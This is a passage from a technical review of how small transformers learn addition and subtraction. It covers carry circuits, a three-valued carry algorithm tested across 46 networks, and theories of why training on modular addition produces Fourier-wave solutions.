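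A single layer could in principle handle long cascades. A head could give each column a tenth of the weight of the column to its left, which would combine all the lower digits into a single number for the MLP to compare with a threshold. But for the first digit of a five-digit sum, the MLP would have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000, and training did not find such a solution. Quirke and colleagues added more cascades to the data, which sped up training but did not lower the final loss. Using four or five heads did not help, and neither did replacing the equals sign with the word "equals". The word gave the network more positions before its first answer digit, but a single layer could not have passed anything useful from those positions to the later ones.

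### Adding first and carrying afterwards

Kruthoff studied three-digit sums below 1,000, mostly with encoder-only transformers, in which every position can attend to every other. The question ends with three equals signs, and the network gives all three answer digits at once, one at each sign. Kruthoff trained each network on 30 per cent of the 500,500 sums. Each had two heads and 128 neurons per layer.

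The one-layer networks never reached perfect accuracy. Their attention suddenly formed a staircase pattern during training, but their internal values did not separate sums that needed a carry from the rest. All six two-layer networks with the main settings added perfectly, and Kruthoff found the same sequence of steps in them.

In the first layer, each attention head copies the vector of one digit in a column to the position of the other digit. The residual stream already holds that other digit's vector, so the two are added. When Kruthoff removed the residual stream's contribution, average accuracy fell to 0.13. After the first layer, the main direction of variation separates columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest, and columns that sum to 9 form their own group.

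The second layer's attention then brings in information from the column to the right. One head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, matters most for this. Afterwards, the values are grouped by whether a digit needs a carry, and the final MLP adds the carry. The table gives the share of correct digits, averaged over the six networks, after Kruthoff set the output of either part to zero. The sums in the table are examples of each type.

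| Type of sum | Answer digit | Carry needed | Without decision head | Without final MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 456 | Hundreds | No | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 123 + 456 | Tens | No | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 150 + 270 | Hundreds | Yes | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 105 + 207 | Tens | Yes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 455 + 246 | Hundreds | Yes, across a 9 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The size of the errors is more informative than their number. Without the final MLP, the wrong digits in the last three rows were exactly one too low, so the network had done everything except add the carry. General damage would not produce such a regular error. Without the decision head, the networks still added every carry that was needed, but often added one that was not. Kruthoff describes the ablated networks as unsure in those cases. But their accuracy varied widely, with a spread of about 0.38, so an average near one half may combine networks that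 were mostly right with others that were mostly wrong.

### How general the two-layer result is

To find the neurons that add the carry, Kruthoff selected those that were more active on sums with a carry than on sums without one. In one network, about 86 neurons met this criterion. Removing them reduced accuracy to zero wherever a carry was needed and left all other digits correct. Adding 1 to each wrong digit restored perfect accuracy. These neurons make up about two-thirds of the layer's 128, so they are not a small specialised group.

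Kruthoff varied the weight decay, the amount of training data, the number of neurons and the depth, and concluded that the algorithm recurs. Some results weaken that conclusion somewhat. Without weight decay, removing the whole final MLP isolated the carry in only one of six networks, and Kruthoff had to select neurons in the others. With 1,024 neurons, the selected group grew to about 650. One network trained on only 10 per cent of the sums moved the carry information in the first layer instead of the second. In three-layer networks, removing any single head from the last two layers had no significant effect, and Kruthoff suggests that the decision is spread across several heads.

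The networks also did not learn a carry rule that works for numbers of every length. Versions with room for longer numbers, trained only on three-digit sums, solved 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums. Adding 100 six-digit examples to the training data raised this accuracy to 93 per cent. The staircases then extended over all six digits, but removing the final MLP no longer affected only the carries.

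Three-digit sums below 1,000 do not include the case that Quirke and Barez's network got wrong, because the hundreds never produce a carry and so a carry can cross only the tens. Kruthoff's four-digit network does test this case, since its questions include carries across two 9s. It reached perfect accuracy, and removing its final MLP left every digit that needed a carry exactly one too low. However, Kruthoff analysed only one such network, and the separation by carry was less clean in its highest digit.

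Kruthoff also looked for the algorithm in Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, three language models with seven billion weights each. On 1,000 four-digit sums, Alpaca's accuracy was 0.33, Llemma's was 0.87 and Zephyr's was 0.85. Each model had well over a hundred heads with at least a partial staircase. Removing a selected pair of these heads lowered accuracy to 0.17 in Alpaca, 0.30 in Llemma and about 0.35 in Zephyr. In Llemma, the residual stream separated sums by whether they needed a carry, most visibly in layer 25.

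Kruthoff calls this evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because any method of adding has to bring the digits together, even the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Removing the heads that do this would therefore harm every method. A sharper test would be to remove an MLP and see whether answers come out exactly one too low, but that test is missing for these models. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that pretrained models look only one digit ahead for a carry, which would make them more like the one-layer network.

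### Depth, visibility and the limits of ablation

Unlike the one-layer network, the encoder networks have a second layer and answer positions that can exchange information in both directions. Either difference could explain their success. Kruthoff's decoder-only networks help separate these explanations because each position sees only itself and earlier tokens. With two layers, they also computed the column sums first and added carries in the final MLP, using about 92 neurons. The first layer can store each column sum at the second number's digit, and positions from the equals sign onwards can read those sums in the second layer, so the network does not need to see all the answer positions at once.

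The second layer matters more. Quirke and colleagues trained a two-layer network with the same number of heads and the same random seed as their one-layer network, but half as many training steps. It made no mistakes in a million five-digit questions. Their two-layer network with only two heads did not reach a comparably low loss, so depth alone is not enough.

The off-by-one errors are strong evidence that Kruthoff's final MLP adds the carry, but ablation does not show how the decision head gets the right answer when a carry starts several columns away. Activation patching is better suited to that question, and Quirke and colleagues later used it to test such carries.

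## Testing the carry algorithm across 46 trained networks

Quirke and Barez had compared their one-layer adder with only one other network. That network was trained from a different seed with a different method, and it wrote a plus sign before each answer, but it relied on the same sub-tasks and failed on the same long cascades. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (previously titled *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*), Quirke and colleagues extended the comparison to 46 networks, most of them deep enough to resolve such cascades. An earlier version of the paper covered 44. Quirke and colleagues conclude that the accurate networks share the same basic circuit, built around a carry that can have three values instead of two.

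### A carry with three values

If the two digits of a column sum to 9, whether it passes on a carry depends on the columns further right. Quirke and colleagues therefore give each column one of three values, with $U$ for uncertain:

$$T_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } D_i+D'_i \le 8\\ U & \text{if } D_i+D'_i = 9\\ 1 & \text{if } D_i+D'_i \ge 10.\end{cases}$$

A rule called TriAdd combines two neighbouring columns. If the higher column has the value 0 or 1, that value stands. If it has the value $U$, the lower column's value replaces it:

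$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(x,y) = \begin{cases}x & \text{if } x = 0 \text{ or } x = 1\\ y & \text{if } x = U.\end{cases}$$

Applying the rule all the way down to the units gives the resolved carry, which is always 0 or 1. With $V_i$ for the resolved carry out of column $i$ and $S_i$ for the digit sum as before,

$$V_i = \mathrm{TriAdd}(T_i, V_{i-1}), \qquad V_{-1} = 0, \qquad A_i = (S_i + V_{i-1}) \bmod 10.$$

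The first digit of the answer is the resolved carry out of the highest column. Under the rule, a carry can travel any number of columns.

It also allows a network to combine columns in any grouping. If the hundreds and tens are both uncertain, the network can store a single uncertain value for the pair before it processes the units. An earlier version of the paper gave a slightly different table for TriAdd, in which a column that sums to 9 keeps the value 9 even when the column below it produces no carry. That version works only if the network combines columns from the units upwards. For 555 + 428, starting from the top would let the carry from the units skip the tens and produce 1983 instead of 983.

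Engineers use the same idea to speed up addition in hardware. Kruthoff compared the two-layer networks with a full adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. A chain of full adders passes a carry along one column at a time. A carry-lookahead adder works out in advance how whole groups of columns would respond to a carry. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) describes one such design, with a "generate" signal for groups that produce a carry on their own and a "propagate" signal for groups that would produce one if they received one. The value $U$ corresponds to a column that propagates a carry without generating one.

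### 555 + 448, token by token

The table below shows the algorithm computing 555 + 448 = 1003, starting when the network reads the first digit of the second number. The networks write a sign before the answer.

| Token just read | Column | What the network can now work out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hundreds, 5 + 4 = 9 | Hundreds uncertain | |
| 4 | Tens, 5 + 4 = 9 | Tens uncertain, so both still uncertain | |
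| 8 | Units, 5 + 8 = 13 | Units carry, so the tens and hundreds do too | |
| = | | The operation is addition | + |
| + | | The resolved carry out of the hundreds is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Hundreds | Digit sum 9, plus 1 from the tens | 0 |
| 0 | Tens | Digit sum 9, plus 1 from the units | 0 |
| 0 | Units | Digit sum 3, with no incoming carry | 3 |

If the last digit of the question were 3, the units would sum to 8 and both uncertain columns would resolve to 0.

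Trained networks do not follow this schedule exactly. Quirke and colleagues mapped a five-digit adder in detail. As it reads the second number, it computes the three-valued carry for the hundreds column at the hundreds digit and the one for the tens column at the tens digit. At the units digit, it combines the tens with the units. It does not process the two highest columns until the equals sign, although it could have processed them first.

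When the same network later needs the carry out of the tens, it also recalculates most of it from the two tens digits, and uses the value it stored earlier only when the units make a difference. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learned the simple carry early, since it is right about 90 per cent of the time, and added the correction later.

### Training on the cases that fail

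Most of the networks have two or three layers, three or four attention heads per layer and about 10 million weights. Training usually ran for 15,000 to 85,000 steps, with 64 new questions per step. Quirke and colleagues enriched 60 per cent of the data with hard cases, which they chose by looking for the types of question that the networks got wrong, mainly long cascades. Each run took at most about an hour on one modest graphics processor.

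The paper's figures understate how much random data needs this correction. Quirke and colleagues divide five-digit questions into six classes by how many columns a carry passes through, and put the deepest class at about 2 per cent. But the frequencies they give for all six classes match the number of columns that sum to 10 or more on their own. Their example for the deepest class, 11111 + 88889, is a real cascade, in which the units start a carry and four columns that sum to 9 pass it on. Only about 1 in 22,000 random five-digit questions has a cascade this long, or about 180 in four million.

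A network counts as accurate if it makes fewer than 10 errors in a million questions, and 29 of the 46 meet this standard. An earlier version of the paper lists the errors of 41 networks individually. The table summarises these errors, leaving out the one-layer adder and two networks with unusual training, which are discussed under subtraction below.

| Networks | Digits | Addition errors per million | Subtraction errors per million |
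|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 5 to 13 | 0 to 3 | |
| Addition only | 14 | 199 | |
| Addition only | 15 | 10 | |
| Subtraction only | 6 | | 0 |
| Subtraction only | 10 | | 6,672 |
| Both, trained from scratch | 5 to 8 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 7 |
| Both, trained from scratch | 9 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 10 to 295 |
| Both, trained from scratch | 13 | 399 | 4,164 |
| Both, started from an adder | 5 to 11 | 0 to 11,066 | 0 to 1,196 |

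Longer numbers are harder, but length alone does not explain the errors. Of the networks that learned both operations from scratch, the eleven-digit one made 13 subtraction errors, while the ten-digit one made 295. Extra training did not fix the thirteen-digit network, which ran for 685,000 steps.

The standard is demanding for short numbers but less so for long ones. If the million questions are random, as the one-layer network's error rate suggests, about 45 of the five-digit sums contain a full-length cascade, so a network that got only those wrong would fail. With ten digits, a network could carry correctly across five 9s, always fail at six, and still make only about two errors. Quirke and colleagues also built a separate test set by hand to cover the known rare cases.

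### How strong the evidence is

The broadest evidence comes from an automated search of the trained networks. Quirke and colleagues define a node as an attention head or an MLP at one token position. For each node, the search records which tokens the node attends to, and which answer digits and types of question the network gets wrong when the node is ablated. It also looks for nodes that fit a sub-task of the algorithm, such as adding the hundreds digits.

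One head in the five-digit adder works at the last digit of the second number, where the network should combine the carries from the tens and the units. The result should affect the hundreds digit and the digits above it. As expected, ablating the head damaged the four highest of the six answer digits and left the tens and units digits intact.

Quirke and colleagues also examined the main directions in which the outputs of individual heads vary. For several heads, the outputs form three clusters that match the values 0, $U$ and 1. For others, the pattern fits two values as well as three. The algorithm would work with either number after small changes, so these heads do not show how many values the network distinguishes at that point.

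They first considered two other algorithms for the same network. In one, the network checks separately for every possible cascade, such as the highest column carrying, or the highest column summing to 9 while the next one carries. They rejected this on what they describe as an intuition, because the network seemed to use too few nodes for it. In the other, the network stores the full sum of each column and corrects the sums from right to left, so that every answer digit is ready at the equals sign. Training doesn't require this, since each digit only has to be right when the network outputs it. The trained network keeps calculating digit sums at each later position, which is good evidence against this second design.

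Activation patching tests more directly what a node does. In the earlier version, Quirke and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from one question into another, and every result was consistent with the algorithm. But for the carry heads, most results showed only that a head responds when a certain column produces a carry, and that this affects the expected answer digits. An algorithm with a two-valued carry would give the same results, so they did not confirm the step that distinguishes the new algorithm from the old one, in which an uncertain column takes its value from below.

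The latest version addresses this gap with four worked examples in representative networks. Quirke and colleagues patched the nodes that produce carries and those that combine them with digit sums, and compared the effects with controls. They report that the results confirm the resolved carry across several columns. They also used path patching, which changes only what one node passes to one other node. The connections they tested deliver the carry, though several do so redundantly. They rate the evidence from node patching as medium to high in strength and the evidence from path patching as medium.

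In another test, which covered five sizes of network and a mixed one, Quirke and colleagues gradually moved the carry input of a combining node from one value to the other. The node's output changed in a single step. An exact algorithm needs this abrupt change because it prevents small errors in the carry from reaching the answer digit.

In the sufficiency test described earlier, 48 of the 152 nodes preserved 0.94 of the accuracy on their own. Random nodes preserved none, but this comparison is weak because a random selection would almost certainly miss some digit sums and fail for that reason alone. Comparing the circuit with versions that lack one supposedly essential node would be more informative. Although 0.94 is high for a test of this kind, it means the isolated circuit gets about six questions in a hundred wrong, while the full network gets fewer than ten in a million wrong. If the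 questions were random, the circuit on its own would be less accurate than the one-layer adder, so the remaining 104 nodes, or the values they normally supply, still contribute to the rare cases.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out three criteria for a circuit: it should preserve the behaviour, concentrate it in a few parts and contain nothing unnecessary. The sufficiency test addresses the first two but not the third. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues from experiments on language tasks that even a small circuit that performs well can misrepresent how the original network works. For the adders, the patching results and the pattern of damaged digits are therefore better evidence for the algorithm than the 0.94.

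### What recurs and what varies

The networks share a division of labour between positions. While a network reads the second number, some heads collect pairs of digits and work out three-valued carries. By the time it writes the first digit of the answer, it has combined these into a resolved carry. From then on, one or two heads at each position attend to the pair of digits for the next answer digit, and the MLP adds the carry to the digits' sum.

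Different networks use different heads for this work. Some use two heads for a digit sum, and others use only one. Some calculate a separate two-valued carry for certain digits, while others use the three-valued carry throughout. Four six-digit adders with the same architecture used between 45 and 52 nodes. Two five-digit adders with the same seed used 46 nodes after 15,000 training steps and 37 after 40,000. Networks also differ in when they resolve the carry and in how many places they keep the same information.

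This redundancy is the main limitation that Quirke and colleagues acknowledge. Ablating one node at a time misses duplicate nodes, so a map of the necessary nodes can be incomplete even if every label on it is right. Draye and colleagues trained a network with a penalty on attention links. Its first layer brings the digits of a column together, and its second computes the carry where necessary. The penalty makes the carry easier to see, but the result does not show how a network trained without it arranges its duplicate nodes.

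Some of the detailed tests are also limited to a single seed. The earlier version's list of 41 networks contains only three different seeds, and for most lengths it has only one addition network. Networks of different sizes start from different weights even if they share a seed, so comparing them is still meaningful. But the comparison is better evidence of how the circuit changes with the length of the numbers than of how often training produces it at a given length.

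### Subtraction and mixed networks

Subtraction has a similar three-valued rule for borrowing. When the answer is positive, a column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, and does not if the upper digit is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does. In 512 − 413, the units borrow because 2 is smaller than 3, the tens borrow because their digits are equal and the units borrow, and the hundreds lose 1, giving 099. In 100000 − 1, the borrow passes through a row of zeros to reach the leading 1.

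The three cases of subtraction correspond to the three cases of addition. If each lower digit $D'_i$ is replaced by $9-D'_i$, columns with equal digits sum to 9, those with a larger upper digit sum to at least 10, and those with a smaller upper digit sum to at most 8. Uncertain columns are therefore equally common in both operations, so long cascades alone don't explain why most networks make more errors in subtraction.

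Subtraction also requires the network to choose a sign before it writes any digits. The highest column in which the two numbers differ determines the sign. For 413 − 512, the answer is negative because 4 is less than 5 in the hundreds column. The network then has to write the digits of 512 − 413, so a column now needs a borrow when the digit from the first number, 413, is larger.

The networks can choose the sign with the same three-valued comparison that they use for borrowing. In the earlier version, Quirke and colleagues also describe a two-valued comparison, which only records whether one digit is larger. In their description, the network moves to the next column whenever the upper digit is not larger. That rule gives the wrong sign for 1900 − 2100, because it passes over the thousands, finds that 9 is larger than 1 and chooses plus. To get the sign right, the network must treat equal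 digits differently from smaller ones. Ablating the nodes that make these comparisons reversed the signs of answers, so the networks use them.

In some mixed networks, the first digit of the question also influences the sign of the answer, before the network has read anything else. Quirke and colleagues suggest that a first digit of 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely, and note that this guess must sometimes favor the wrong sign. The network otherwise appears to follow an exact procedure. To meet the accuracy bar, its exact comparison has to outweigh this heuristic almost every time.

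Many mixed networks began training with the weights of a network already trained to add. One of them used 96 nodes, 48 of which it inherited from the addition network. It used 61 nodes for addition, 70 for subtraction with a positive answer and 53 for subtraction with a negative answer, so each node was used for about two of the three operations on average. Of the 48 inherited nodes, 42 still contributed to addition and 40 to subtraction with a positive answer.

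Quirke and colleagues hypothesise that a head that brings two digits together supplies all three possible results at once (the sum, the difference and the reversed difference), so it would not need information about the operation. Other heads attend to the operator and the sign of the answer, and the MLP could use this information to select the right result. The attention patterns support this account of selection, but the claim that one head supplies all three results remains a hypothesis.

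The adder's weights could have forced this sharing, but the latest version reports the same kind of shared nodes in networks that learned both operations from scratch. Quirke and colleagues also tried copying the adder's weights back into the network every 100 steps. They concluded that this restricts learning too much, but their results were mixed. A network with all its inherited parts restored made 3,120 subtraction errors per million, while one with only its attention heads restored made 8 and met the accuracy threshold for both operations. Two networks are too few to show how freely the attention heads must be able to change.

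Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that their maps of subtraction are less complete than their maps of addition. A common algorithm is plausible because the two operations are related, but the patching evidence for borrows does not match the evidence for carries.

### The networks that passed the bar

Quirke and colleagues report the shared circuit for the 29 of the 46 networks that are accurate. An accurate adder that writes from the left must resolve any cascade of carries before its first digit, so finding a resolved carry in these networks is expected. How they resolve it is more informative, because an accurate network could have used another method, such as the weighted sum of lower digits mentioned earlier. These networks use three-valued carries that they prepare while reading the question, with partial recalculation later.

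Some of the accurate networks are also not independent cases. Of the 41 networks in the earlier list, 28 meet the same standard when it is applied to each operation separately. Ten of those 28 started with the weights of an adder, so they already contained an addition circuit before training. They show that the circuit survives further training and can be extended to subtraction, but not that training produces it again. The choice of architecture also filtered the sample, since Quirke and colleagues settled on two layers with three heads after smaller designs failed.

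Examining the other 17 networks could show whether the skeleton explains the accuracy. If the failing networks have the same nodes but less precise carries, the skeleton is common but insufficient for accurate arithmetic. If they lack the resolved carry, its presence would explain the difference. The one-layer adder supports the second possibility, but it is too shallow for a fair comparison with the rest. Some of the data for such a study are available in *QuantaMaths_sub_d10_l2_h3_t75K_s173289*, where Quirke released the weights of the ten-digit subtraction network with 6,672 errors per million, along with files describing the behaviour and apparent sub-tasks of its nodes.

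The results show that small transformers can learn to carry across many columns. According to the introduction of *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), earlier work suggests that transformers do not acquire a genuine mechanism for this, but the studies it cites concern pretrained language models and small networks that multiply. For addition, networks trained on enough long cascades are a counterexample. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in the same way, and their training data differed from ordinary text in the way that mattered most for the carry.

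## Theory of why training produces Fourier solutions

The training data for modular addition contains no sines or cosines, and a stored table would fit the training examples equally well. A theory of why sines and cosines appear so regularly has to explain why they are a better solution than other weights that give the same answers, and how gradient descent, which improves random weights in small steps, arrives at them. Most of the theory deals with networks simpler than a transformer, with one hidden layer, no attention and usually no embedding table.

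### Weights written down by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, constructed weights that add modulo $p$ without any training. Each neuron has one weight for every possible first number $n$, one for every possible second number $m$ and one for every candidate answer $q$. It adds the two input weights and squares the sum, where most networks would apply ReLU. Gromov sets all of a neuron's weights to waves of a single frequency $k$. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, the neuron adds

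$$\big(\cos(wn+\varphi_1)+\cos(wm+\varphi_2)\big)^2\cos(wq+\varphi_3)$$

to the logit of $q$. This product is a sum of several waves, including

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w(n+m-q)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big).$$

Apart from the shift $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$, this is the Clock's score for $q$. Gromov chooses random phases that satisfy $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, which removes the shift from this wave only. Across many neurons, the other waves have different shifts and nearly cancel, while this one adds up to a peak at the correct answer. Extra neurons reuse the same frequencies with different phases, so they improve the cancellation without adding new features.

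Training produces nearly the same weights. Gromov trained networks on about half of the modulo-97 table, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The weights became periodic as the networks generalised, and $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered around zero. The trained phases cancelled the unwanted waves better than random phases do. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), networks that add four numbers modulo 11 also learned weights close to those given by a formula of this kind.

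The formula suits squaring neurons best. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compares hand-built networks over 40 random seeds. Cosine input weights gave the highest accuracy with squaring neurons, but square waves, which jump between two values, did better than cosines with ReLU neurons at every width. Results proved for squaring neurons may therefore describe ReLU networks only approximately. Showing that the formula works also does not explain why training should prefer it to other solutions.

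### The largest margin for a given weight size

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showed that wave solutions have the largest margin possible for a given total size of the weights. The margin is the lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one, on the question where this lead is smallest. The size of the weights has to be fixed because any network can enlarge its margin by scaling them up. In a network of squaring neurons, for example, doubling every weight multiplies every logit by eight. The margin is also relevant to training. By a known theorem, as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the weights with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin for their size.

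Morwani and colleagues measure size with an unusual norm. If $\omega_i$ contains all the weights into and out of neuron $i$, the norm is

$$\|\theta\|_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_i \|\omega_i\|_2^3\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead of cubes. The cubes match this network because a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so splitting the same output among several neurons doesn't increase the penalty. With squares, one large neuron would produce more output than several small ones for the same penalty.

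For a prime modulus $p$ and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, they prove that the largest possible margin on the complete addition table is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}.$$

In every network that reaches it, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition. Each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies occurs in at least one neuron. For $p = 113$, such a network uses all 56 frequencies and has at least 448 neurons.

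The proof starts from an easier quantity, the correct logit's lead over the wrong ones, averaged over all wrong answers and all questions. This average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. Within a neuron, each frequency contributes the product of its strengths in the weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The squares of these strengths, added up over all frequencies in the neuron, have a fixed limit. Splitting that total equally between two frequencies divides each strength by 1.41 and each product by 2.83, so the two products together reach only 71 per cent of what a single frequency would give. The best neurons therefore use one frequency each.

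Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons so that all wrong answers tie and the correct answer has the same lead on every question. The smallest lead therefore equals the average lead, which is already as large as possible, so no other network can have a larger margin. Every frequency has to appear for the wrong answers to tie. Modulo 113, cosines of equal amplitude at all 56 frequencies add up to 56 at the correct answer and to −0.5 at every other candidate. If any frequency is missing, some wrong answers score higher than others.

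In their experiments, networks with squaring neurons and the special norm approached the predicted margin, and each neuron's input weights were almost entirely concentrated at one frequency. ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty came close, with the strongest frequency accounting for about 90 per cent of the power in most neurons.

This result conflicts with the behavior of transformers, which use only a handful of frequencies. But the theorem assumes one hidden layer and no embedding table, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks of that kind do use nearly every frequency. The embedding table is therefore a likely source of the difference. All neurons read the same table, so a network might need less total weight if it stores only a few frequencies there, but nobody appears to have proved this.

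Morwani and colleagues extend their theorem to some other groups, including the permutations of five objects. For these groups, each neuron's weights belong to a single representation. This explains part of what Chughtai and colleagues saw, but it does not settle whether networks multiply matrices or compare cosets, because both algorithms can use the weight patterns the theorem describes.

### Margins and unseen sums

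The margin theorem assumes training on the complete table, so it cannot explain why a network gives correct answers to sums it has never seen. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) supplies part of that link for squaring networks. Suppose a network with $h$ neurons and weights of size at most $r$ answers $n$ training examples with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error on new examples is then at most of the order of

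$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\cdot\sqrt[3]{\frac{h^2}{\gamma/r^3}}.$$

This limit is lower when there are more training examples, or when weights of the same size produce a larger margin. Solutions with large margins should therefore need less data, although the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) replaces ReLU with a sine. Two sine neurons can add any fixed number of terms exactly, because they can supply the sine and cosine of the total angle, whereas the number of ReLU neurons has to grow in proportion to the number of terms. That lower bound is uninformative for a sum of two numbers, the main task here. In experiments, though, sine networks consistently generalised better than ReLU networks, and transformers with sine neurons needed fewer examples. These results support the view that waves suit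 the task and that building them from ReLU is inefficient.

### Why weight decay replaces a memorised solution

During grokking, a general solution replaces a memorised one that already fits the training examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how efficiently each circuit uses its weights to produce logits. Once a network answers all its training questions correctly, larger logits still lower the loss, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces larger logits from the same total weight.

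Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit needs extra weight for each example it stores, whereas a general circuit needs no change for new ones. Varma and colleagues therefore predict a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient and eventually replaces the memorising one, with a delay if it develops more slowly. In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength, grokking disappeared when they removed either the general table's efficiency advantage or its slower learning.

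Experiments on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113 tested the predictions. Some networks were trained on random answers, which they could only memorise. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits. Networks that had generalised, with over 95 per cent of the logits' size coming from the expected waves, needed weights of the same size however many examples they were trained on. The results varied a lot with the random seed, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

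A more surprising prediction is that a network should lose its general solution if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table and then on a small part of it. When that part was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". Changing the weight decay hardly moved the threshold, as they had predicted. The effect also appeared on many other tasks.

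Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table, at least six generalised late and only partly. One reached 83 per cent accuracy. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allows partial generalisation but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues also suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

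*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also connects generalisation with the size of the weights. In five configurations of the same width, generalisation began at a similar average weight size, 0.0219 with a spread of 0.0032. Weight decay worked well only within a narrow range of strengths. This is consistent with the fixed threshold for ungrokking, which concerns the end result of training, because the strength of weight decay can still determine how long training takes and whether the network can fit its examples.

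Varma and colleagues call their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since networks such as Gromov's grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself similarly favors efficient circuits. Their argument explains why training favors a general solution, but not why that solution consists of waves, because any exact method of adding would stay equally efficient as the data grew. The margin theorem explains why the solution uses waves.

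The argument also assumes that a model can only memorise or learn the general solution. Varma and colleagues expect models trained on realistic data to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. Such models could also learn partial rules that cover some inputs with moderate efficiency, and then there would be no reason to expect one compact circuit to replace all the others.

### A race between frequencies

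Neither margin nor efficiency describes the path from random weights to waves. He, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived equations for the early part of it. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let $\alpha$ be its strength in the input weights and $\beta$ its strength in the output weights. Let $D$ be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Both numbers share the same input weights in this network, so $D = 0$ is Gromov's phase condition. While all weights are small, the two strengths change at the rates

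$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

and $D$ moves towards zero.

The equations contain no terms for other neurons or other frequencies. At the start, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so the neurons do not yet affect one another. The waves of different frequencies also evolve independently, so what He and colleagues call competition is more like a race in separate lanes. A frequency grows faster when it is better aligned and when it is stronger. One that is misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks at first, which delays its growth.

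Small differences between frequencies at the start become large. With perfect alignment and $\alpha=\sqrt{2}\,\beta$, $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $\beta^2$. Suppose one frequency starts at strength 1 and another at 0.9. The second is at 4.7 when the first reaches 10, and only at 8.3 when the first reaches 100, so the neuron ends up with practically one frequency.

He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably come to dominate. Their abstract also presents the effect of initial strength as proven, but the support for it comes from experiments, in which frequencies that started stronger also finished stronger. They also show that, while the weights are small, lowering the loss is nearly the same as raising the average margin. Early training therefore pushes each neuron towards the single-frequency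 weights that Morwani and colleagues identified as optimal.

The equations are for squaring neurons, but training such neurons is often unstable because a few of them grow too fast and dominate. With ReLU, He and colleagues found that a neuron keeps its main frequency and adds small amounts of its multiples. The trained input weights also contained three and five times the main frequency. A square wave consists of a wave and its odd multiples, so this agrees with the preference for square waves in the hand-built ReLU networks. Their formal result for ReLU allows only odd multiples in the output weights, but the trained output weights also contained double the main frequency.

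### How the neurons vote

Different neurons start from different random weights, so different frequencies win in them. No single neuron identifies the answer reliably, but the network can add up their contributions, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. For the numbers $x$ and $y$, the useful part of a neuron's contribution to candidate $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(x-y)}{2}\right)\cos(w(x+y-j)).$$

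The first factor is the square of the Pizza's blind-spot factor. By standard identities, the product equals

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(x+y-j))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2x-j))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2y-j)).$$

So each neuron supports the correct answer, $x+y$, and gives half as much support to $2x$ and to $2y$. The neuron's contribution also contains waves that depend on its own phase, and these cancel if the phases are spread evenly round the circle. With $N$ neurons of equal strength $a$ at every frequency, the logit of $j$ is

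$$\frac{aN}{2}\left(-1+\frac{p}{2}\,[j=x+y]+\frac{p}{4}\,[j=2x]+\frac{p}{4}\,[j=2y]\right),$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo $p$ and 0 if it does not.

For $p=23$, $x=3$ and $y=5$, the formula gives the following logits, in units of $aN/2$.

| Candidate | Source of the peak | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 + 5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 3 + 3 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 5 + 5 | 4.75 |
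| Each of the other 20 | none | −1 |

The correct peak rises 11.5 above the floor, and the two false peaks rise half as much, 5.75. The false peaks never disappear when the two numbers differ, but the correct peak is still the highest, and larger weights widen the gap. If $x=y$, all three peaks fall on the same candidate.

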